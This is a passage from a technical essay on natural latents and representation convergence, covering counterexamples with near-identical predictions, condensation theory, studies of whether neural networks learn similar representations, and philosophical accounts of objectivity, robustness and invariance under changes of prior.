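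| Length ρ of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The canonical correlation would be 1 if the embeddings were linear transformations of each other. The same construction shows that two networks can both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have unrelated embeddings.

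This is because an embedding's position depends on the relative probabilities of all the labels, including those with almost no probability. Suppose that for a picture of a truck, one network gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and "horse" one in a billion, and the other network reverses these. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.00001 bits, but their log-odds between "ship" and "horse" differ by 20 bits.

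The channel counterexample relies on the same weakness of KL divergence, but in it Alice and Bob disagree about which outcome is nearly impossible. Nielsen and colleagues' networks agree about almost every label, and no experiment of reasonable size would distinguish them, so their example is harder to dismiss as a disagreement that the agents could settle by observation.

However, they use a much stricter standard of similarity. If the labels are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating each cluster to its new place produces the new embeddings. A nonlinear function can then compute one network's embedding from the other's, so Wentworth and Lorell would call these latents isomorphic. By contrast, no function can recover the channel's million-bit string from a constant.

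The label is also a natural latent that the two networks share. It trivially mediates between the picture and the label, and a confident network can almost determine it from the picture. If a network gives its preferred label a probability of 99.99 per cent and divides the rest among nine others, the redundancy error is less than 0.002 bits. Both embeddings determine the label to within that error, as Theorem 1 requires. The networks arrange the clusters differently, but the theorem doesn't imply that the arrangements should match.

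The channel's Alice and Bob pass the linear test. Given the input string, Alice's log-odds for the matching output against any other single output are about 1,000,050 bits, and Bob's are about 999,950. Both consider all the non-matching outputs equally likely, so their log-odds are proportional. If we wrote their predictions in the networks' form, their embeddings would therefore be the same up to scale. (The networks would need about 2^1,000,000 dimensions, which is too many to build in practice.) Bob's embedding has to contain the whole input string, because even he thinks the matching output is far more likely than any other single output. He can replace the string with a constant only because an approximate natural latent can leave out a billionth of a bit of dependence.

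The two counterexamples have different causes. The networks' embeddings contain details that are not natural, and small changes in predictions can rearrange those details. In the channel, the latents differ because each agent neglects a possibility that the other considers almost certain.

### A distance that counts improbable labels

Nielsen and colleagues propose a replacement for KL divergence that compares log-probabilities directly, so that unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. For each label y, they take the standard deviation, over inputs, of

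log P(y | x) / s − log P′(y | x) / s′

where s and s′ measure how much the log-odds of y against the reference label vary between inputs in each network. They do the same with inputs and labels exchanged. The *log-likelihood variance distance* is the largest of these values, or of two further terms that compare the scales s and s′ and normally have very little weight. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. In the simulation above, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

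If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the embeddings, after a suitable linear change of coordinates, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. A dissimilarity of zero means that rotating and rescaling one set of embeddings turns it into the other. The bound is uninformative once it reaches 1, so ε has to be below 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and below 0.0005 for thousand-dimensional ones. The theorem also needs the log-probabilities of all the labels but one.

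Wentworth and Lorell wanted an error measure that obeys the triangle inequality, but this distance would not solve the problem in the channel example. Dividing by s and s′ removes the only difference between Alice's and Bob's log-odds, so the distance between them is practically zero, even though they would bet on a match at opposite odds. The distance is designed to predict whether embeddings match, and the embeddings in that example do match.

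The experiments give only partial support to the theory. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses, so although the rearrangement resembles the permutation in the proof, it isn't a case of close predictions with different embeddings. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also pushes the clusters into a rough ring, which makes such permutations more likely than in an ordinary network.

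They then trained networks to label points in a plane by their angle, using twenty random starts for each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer. They kept the networks that were more than 90 per cent accurate. Wider networks had more similar embeddings, and their predictions were closer to each other by the new distance. Large networks may therefore converge even where no theorem guarantees it, because of how training selects among the many possible solutions.

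### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, is closer to natural latents. It sorts latents by which observables they help to explain. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Material relevant to two questions belongs in one notebook with both tags, since otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both.

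In the probabilistic version, observables replace the questions. The score of a set of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents with more inclusive tags. This score is at least the joint entropy of the observables in the set. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals the joint entropy for every set.

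For example, let G, H, a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = (G, H, a), X2 = (G, H, b), X3 = (G, c)

There is no exact natural latent over all three observables, because only G can be computed from each of them, and G does not explain why X1 and X2 share H. There is, however, a perfect condensation in which G has all three tags, H has the tags of X1 and X2, and a, b and c have one tag each.

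Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show how to convert between the two theories. Tagging a natural latent with every observable, and adding each observable as a latent of its own, gives a condensation with at most about twice the error. In the other direction, all of a condensation's latents with more than one tag together form a weak kind of natural latent, which one can recover from the observables even if any one of them is left out. In the example, this latent is the pair (G, H).

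The correspondence theorem compares collections of latents. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any set of those observables, all of Alice's latents whose tags include the whole set together determine all of Bob's latents whose tags include it, and vice versa. Their individual latents need not match. Bob could replace H with a bit H′ that is 1 when G and H differ. H′ alone gives no information about H, but the pair (G, H′) determines the pair (G, H). For a natural latent tagged with every observable, the collection is just that latent, and the theorem reduces to Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result.

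As stated, the theorem requires equal distributions, because it compares two ways of explaining the same random variables. Demski's remark that the prior doesn't matter when a condensation is perfect refers only to the prior over which questions visitors will ask, so Alice and Bob can disagree about that prior without affecting the result.

In the exact case, Alice and Bob don't need equal distributions, only to rule out the same outcomes. The argument is elementary, though it isn't in these posts. In a perfect condensation, any single observable on a latent's list of tags determines that latent. Alice's collection for a set of observables is therefore a redund over that set, and since Bob rules out the same outcomes, it is a redund under his probabilities too. In his model, two observables are independent given the latents that carry both their tags, so by Theorem 1 those latents determine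 her collection. Adding the remaining observables one at a time narrows those latents down to his collection for the whole set. The same argument works with the roles reversed. Alice and Bob can therefore disagree about how often G is 1 and still have corresponding latents, just as they could with the blocks of numbers.

Organising latents by tags does not protect them against tiny mixtures, so the approximate case has the same loophole as before. For the channel, Alice's notebook with both tags contains a million bits and Bob's is empty, yet each agent's condensation is within about a billionth of a bit of perfect under that agent's own probabilities.

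Perfect condensations are also rare. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and X3 is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so any latent with more than one tag would have to be constant. But latents with one tag each cannot explain why any two of the bits determine the third. Demski notes that some distributions don't even have an approximately perfect condensation.

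Eisenstat's general theorem allows for some error by comparing a collection in one model with a slightly larger one in the other. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes conditions under which this comparison gives a useful match. In one example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. A die's bias can be inferred from a large enough share of the observations that involve it. If the latents affect sufficiently different sets of observations, the latents in two such models pair up one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other.

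A random walk shows why agents' latents may not match one-to-one even when the agents make identical predictions. Alice might record the walk's position at its midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Her records mediate exactly between the pieces of the walk. Bob can do the same with slightly different cutting times. His positions don't match hers individually, but he can estimate each of hers fairly well from a few of his own. Eisenstat leaves open how far this generalises, and would like less artificial examples of the theory.

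### Similar representations in trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that trained networks already converge. Engineers can often merge parts of different networks, for instance, and in 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even across different architectures and kinds of data, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. The original test, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), was whether two models place the same data points close together.

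Since then, the debate has moved from whether representations converge to what they converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on the second question. The answer depends partly on how similarity is measured. *Neighbour overlap* is the share of an input's nearest neighbours in one model that are also its nearest neighbours in another. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another, and equals 1 if the two geometries are the same up to rotation and scale.

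*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrated both kinds of measure. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappeared, which suggests that only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration may have removed the growth in CKA because it was applied to the highest score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also found convergence in some global structure, but this convergence became much weaker as the test required closer agreement on distances.

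This dispute matters less for natural latents than it might seem, because a low CKA score is not evidence against a shared latent. One network could represent temperature along a straight line and another along a coil. Nearby temperatures would be neighbours in both and the longer distances would differ, but each representation would still determine the other.

The most relevant comparisons for different priors are between models trained on different data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. By CKA, the three were more similar to one another than any of them was to FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted similarity better than the training organisation or the data source. Neighbour overlap did not separate FLAN-T5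 from the other three. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because it includes only four models and their architecture is tied to their training task and data.

A high score may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for models with random parameters, so training had made them less alike. The paper attributes the similarity that remains to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data, and finds it mainly in the layers that process the input. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. If the models learned from similar data, we can infer little from their agreement about what would happen with different priors.

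Even a perfect similarity score would not establish a shared natural latent. These measures compare representations of whole inputs, without dividing them into X1 and X2, so they test neither mediation nor redundancy. Two networks that copied their inputs would score 1 on any data, including pure noise, whose parts share no information. The scores are also averages, so they can be high even if one model doesn't represent something rare, such as a fault in one gas tank out of a thousand.

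A more direct test would divide the data, for example into the two halves of a long document. Researchers would look for a variable that they can estimate from one network's activations on either half, and that accounts for the dependence the network predicts between the halves. They would then check whether the other network's activations determine this variable, and repeat the test with networks whose training data, and therefore predictions, differ by known amounts. A reader discussing *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* proposed matching the internal structure of two AI systems trained on the same prediction task, but wasn't sure what should count as success. Mediation and redundancy would provide one criterion.

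Another reader there thought partly overlapping data was the more interesting case. If one agent has spreadsheets A and AB, and another has B and AB, the second may have no latent that can store what the first learned from A. Wentworth agreed that the theorem's setting was oversimplified in this respect. Networks trained on different but overlapping collections of text are in a similar position, and a test restricted to what both collections cover could miss concepts that only one network has.

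## What agreement across priors shows about objectivity

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found the same natural latent in networks that had learned from different data. They might conclude that the latent is a feature of the world, which both networks had discovered. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Agents with different priors come to make the same predictions.
2. They divide the observables in the same way.
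3. A natural latent exists over that division.
4. The agents' latents are therefore equivalent.
5. What does not vary with the prior belongs to the world and not to the observer.

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents translate, so they do not need step 5. But their paper is partly motivated by the question of how a scientist can justify choosing one set of concepts over another, and step 5 would give an appealing answer.

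Step 1 is Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which holds only under certain conditions and generally makes the predictions equal only in the limit. Step 2 is an assumption. Step 3 is a claim about a particular predictive distribution, which one can check by computing the errors, and it is often false. Step 4 is a theorem if the predictions are exactly equal and both latents are natural. Step 5 is a philosophical claim about what exists apart from agents, which the theorems cannot establish because they are about agents' probabilities.

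There is also a gap between steps 1 and 4, because agents whose predictions are only close can have very different natural latents. The argument works best for exact natural latents, which are the rarest kind. The gap doesn't arise for them, because they depend on the agents' probabilities only through which outcomes the agents rule out and whether the latent mediates.

### Three meanings of "objective"

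People may call something objective because different observers agree on it, because it would be the same whatever an observer had believed beforehand, or because it would exist without any observers. Something can be objective in one of these senses but not another. Two agents who both believe in double-tailed coins agree on their latent, but a different prior could give them a different latent. Observers can also disagree about something that doesn't depend on them. A coin may land heads 70 per cent of the time whatever anyone believes, but an agent who is certain that the coin is fair will never accept this.

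Something can be invariant under changes of prior and still not be a fact about the world, because agents with different priors can share a false assumption. Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation, and Alice and Bob both mistake it for a coin with a fixed bias. Alice has a uniform prior over the bias, and Bob has a Beta(50, 50) prior. After 1,000 results, both give heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the next one, although the next result is certain. Whatever their priors over the bias, they would wrongly assume that the results are independent once the bias is known. Someone who knew that the results alternate, but not which side came first, would have an exact natural latent of one bit over any two batches: whether heads fall on odd or even turns. Alice and Bob cannot find this latent by changing their priors over the bias.

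The results about natural latents concern the first two meanings. The translation theorem gives conditions for agreement, and the results about exact latents show which changes of prior leave a latent the same. In *Objectivity as Independence*, Reutlinger (2021) similarly distinguishes the objectivity of scientific evidence, which he defines, from mind-independent existence, which he sets aside. He counts evidence as objective relative to a stated set of alternatives, such as two scientists or two methods, if it would have been the same under each and no evidence undermines this claim. Objectivity then comes in degrees, because some sets of alternatives are larger than others.

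For the two numbers that always fall in the same block, the block is a redund relative to all priors with the same support, but a natural latent only relative to those that also make the numbers independent within each block.

### The same function, different amounts of information

When Alice and Bob give the two blocks different odds, they share the latent's definition but not its information content, which is how much each expects to learn from it. This doesn't mean either of them misunderstands the latent. Rain is the same event in the Sahara and in Bergen, even though it is only surprising in the Sahara.

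So only the definition could be objective in the sense of being the same for all priors. But a shared definition is easy to get, because any function of the data has the same value for everyone who sees the data. For example, everyone who sees the flips will agree on whether the number of heads among the 3rd, 17th and 512th is even, though nobody would call that variable a discovery about the coin.

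Agreement is stronger evidence of objectivity when agents with different priors each search their own predictions for a variable that meets both conditions and arrive at the same function. Agents with exact natural latents do this whenever they rule out the same outcomes. In the channel example, Alice and Bob arrive at different functions, and they agree on the copy-or-noise latent only if both decide to use it. That decision solves a communication problem, but it is not evidence that the world determines which function they should use.

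### Invariance under which changes?

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended something like step 5 in his book *Invariances* (2001). Reutlinger quotes his definition: "an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations". A bottle's shape is objective in this sense because it stays the same when someone turns or moves the bottle. The New York Review of Books explained the idea with temperature scales. The rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 30°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so that comparison is objective by Nozick's criterion. The claim that 40°C is twice as hot as 20°C is not objective, because it fails in Fahrenheit, where the two temperatures are 104 and 68 degrees.

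Reutlinger objects that this makes objectivity too easy. His political convictions would not change if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that does not make them objective. Varying the prior is a better test, because a Bayesian agent's prior contains much of what the agent brings to the data. This counts in favour of step 5.

But what counts as objective depends largely on which priors we admit. If we admit every prior that gives all sixteen pairs of numbers a positive probability, there is no informative exact latent for any of them to share. If we admit only priors that rule out pairs from different blocks, each number always reveals the block.

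Physicists face a similar question about symmetry. In *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, Debs and Redhead (2007) consider whether invariance makes something objective or only reveals a presupposition that came from convention. They contend that the physical sciences can represent reality objectively despite depending on conventions. Something similar may be true here. If pairs from different blocks really cannot occur, an agent who excludes them is right about the world, even if she first excluded them for convenience.

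Brian Skyrms used a related idea, resilience, in his 1980 work on laws of nature. A probability is *resilient* if it hardly changes when an agent learns further facts from some stated set. Before a coin's first flip, an agent with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, and ten heads in a row would raise this to 0.92. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the probability is 0.700, and ten more heads would raise it by only 0.0003. Mediation is a kind of perfect resilience, because once an agent knows the latent, nothing she learns about X1 changes her probabilities for X2.

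Resilience under new evidence is different from invariance under a change of prior, though, and it can be a symptom of dogmatism. The agent who is certain that the coin is fair has the most resilient probability, since no flips can change it. From her probability alone, we could not tell whether it was well supported or she was just dogmatic. Comparing her with agents who have other priors reveals her dogmatism, since their probabilities moved a long way and hers did not.

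### Agreement that comes from shared assumptions

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) defends the idea behind step 5 on more practical grounds. He calls a result *robust* if several independent methods lead to it, and he argues that scientists use robustness to distinguish what is real from artefacts of their methods. We trust our perception of a table, for example, because its edges are in the same place whether we look at it or touch it. If three independent methods each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand.

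Redundancy is a form of robustness within one agent's model, because the agent can find the latent from either of two parts of the data. Wimsatt uses the same idea to explain why seventeenth-century philosophers thought that shape belongs to objects and colour to the perceiver. We can detect shape by sight and by touch, but colour only by sight. If X1 is what someone sees and X2 is what they feel, shape is a redund and colour is not. But if X1 and X2 are two patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour can be a redund. The test can therefore assign colour to the object or to the perceiver, depending on the division that the agents assumed in step 2.

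Robustness also requires the methods to be independent. *Robustness of Climate Models* (Gluck 2023) explains that some climate modellers use the word "robustness" for agreement alone, while others use it for agreement between models that are at least partly independent. Wimsatt describes how biologists were misled about group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive and reproduce. Twelve mathematical models, built by both supporters and sceptics of the idea, nearly all implied that group selection should rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

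Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all of them. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect on selection. The models seemed independent because they differed in many other ways.

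Alice and Bob are in a similar position. They have different priors, but they share their data, their division of the observables and their view of what is impossible. With the alternating machine, they also both assume that the results are independent given the bias, and that assumption misleads them.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, made a more general case against relying on agreement. They were criticising the biologist Richard Levins, who had recommended looking for results that several simplified models share. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that they are all false, or do not know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing.

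If Alice's prior gives some weight to the process that actually produces the data, her predictions will approach the correct ones, and so will the predictions of anyone who comes to agree with her. But agents may all converge on the same mistake if none of their priors includes that process.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that this misses how scientists use their models. Models of the same process share a core C, which researchers believe or want to test, and each adds its own simplifications, V1, V2 and so on. If C and V1 together imply a result R, C and V2 together also imply R, and so on through every admissible alternative, then C implies R by itself. Agreement therefore shows that the result does not depend on the simplifications. Researchers still need observations to show whether the core is true.

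This fits exact natural latents very well. The core is the division of the observables and the set of outcomes that the agents rule out, and the variable part is the probabilities they give to the remaining outcomes. Levins usually has to settle for trying a wide range of alternatives, but for exact latents the graph construction covers all of them at once and proves that the core alone fixes the only possible natural latent. Step 5 should therefore make the weaker claim that what does not vary with the prior depends on what the agents have in common, some of which may come from the world and some from the agents.

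Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives an example of how much one can learn from a conditional result of this kind. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of their average numbers is

predators / prey = r · b / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so prey become more common relative to predators. If it halves r and doubles m, the ratio falls to a quarter. This result survives when Weisberg adds a limit on the number of prey and then a limit on how much each predator can eat. The endless regular cycles in the original model do not survive even the first change. But biologists who want to apply the result to a particular lake must still check that its fish have the structure that the models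 share.

Weisberg does not count the search for agreement as a way to confirm anything by itself. Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that agreement between models can confirm a hypothesis in the same way as agreement between experiments. For a hypothesis H and two reports E1 and E2, he starts from the identity

P(E1, E2 | H) / P(E1, E2 | not H) = [ P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H) ] · [ P(E2 | H) / P(E2 | not H) ] · [ S(H) / S(not H) ]

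where S(H) is P(E1, E2 | H) divided by P(E1 | H) · P(E2 | H), and S(not H) is the same quantity when H is false. Each S measures how much more often the reports occur together than they would if they were independent. Agreement is therefore most valuable when there is no good explanation for it other than H.

Suppose each of two agents would report a structure with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. One report favours the structure by 3 to 1, and two independent reports favour it by 9 to 1. Now suppose the reports are independent if the structure is real, but if it is not, the agents always make the same mistake because they share a false assumption. S(not H) is then about 3.3, and the two reports together favour the structure by only 2.7 to 1, slightly less than one report alone.

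The translation theorem is an extreme case of this. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions over the same division and both use exact natural latents, their latents must match, whether or not they correspond to anything outside the agents. For someone who already knows all this, the match is no further evidence for step 5.

Convergence is also weak evidence if the agents' priors guaranteed it. We learn more by checking whether their predictions come true and whether those predictions contain an informative natural latent, since neither was certain in advance. For example, Alice and Bob agree perfectly about the alternating machine, but their forecasts are no better than guesses.

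### Rival theories with equal predictions

Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to a problem they trace to Quine's 1975 paper *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*. The problem is that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures. If this could happen with any concept, we could never learn from a theory's predictive success whether temperature belongs to a gas or only to our theory of it.

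If two theories make the same predictions about two chunks of gas, and each has an exact natural latent over those chunks, the translation theorem shows that the two latents are the same variable under different labels. The theories may describe that variable in very different words, but the value of either latent determines the value of the other.

Quine's problem remains for other latents. For example, no result of two flips would show whether the believers in double-tailed coins or the believers in double-headed coins are right.

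Agents who share a natural latent can still disagree about where it comes from. Alice's coin and Bob's urn give identical predictions, and if each observable is a long batch of flips, a suitably rounded share of heads is an approximate natural latent in both models. But Alice thinks a fixed bias produces all the results, while Bob thinks each draw changes the chances of the next. They couldn't settle this just by watching the results. If someone forced the first result to be heads, though, Alice would still put the probability that the second is heads at 1/2, while Bob would put it at 2/3. If they count the effects of such interventions among the observables, their predictions differ, so the theorem doesn't apply to their full theories.

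Wentworth and Lorell also argue that concepts converge in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. This is good evidence that people tend to form similar concepts, but weaker evidence that agents with different priors would. Babies and adults have similar brains and senses, and so probably similar priors. As with the models of group selection, the agreement may come largely from what they share.

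### What still depends on the agents

One can object that the natural latent still depends on the agents, because they choose how to divide the observables. A modest reply is that facts can be relative without being subjective. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame should measure the same speed.

A better reply is to look for latents that remain natural under many divisions. A coin's bias does well by this standard, because it is natural across almost any two large batches of flips. By contrast, the four-bit string can be split into two parts in seven ways, and no latent is natural for more than two of them. In Reutlinger's terms, the bias is objective relative to a larger set of alternatives. Wimsatt also recommends the psychologist Donald Campbell's method of drawing an object's boundaries where several independent ways of detecting it agree.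 This makes the choice of division less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the ways of detecting the object.

Agents must also rule out the same outcomes for their exact latents to match. They cannot learn from data alone which outcomes are impossible, because evidence can bring an outcome's probability to zero only if one of the agent's hypotheses already ruled it out. Agents must therefore assume that some outcomes are impossible, and they may be wrong. If Alice and Bob both mistakenly rule out pairs from different blocks, neither can use Bayes' rule to update on the first such pair they see, because the rule is undefined for events of probability zero.

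Approximate latents make this requirement less strict, provided that the agents' predictions are close in total variation distance and the latent holds few bits.

A further objection is that each agent measures equivalence by its own probabilities, so Alice may think that two latents almost always match while Bob thinks that they almost never do. But if both latents are functions of the observables, the agents can compare them on real data. Suppose they translate Alice's latent into Bob's on 1,000 independent samples and never find a mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were above 0.3 per cent, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent, regardless of either agent's prior.

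Such a test can still miss rare differences that matter. In the gas tank example, one tank in 1,000 has a fault that only Alice's latent records. A sample of 1,000 tanks has a 37 per cent chance of containing no faulty tank, in which case the two latents would match on every tank in the sample.
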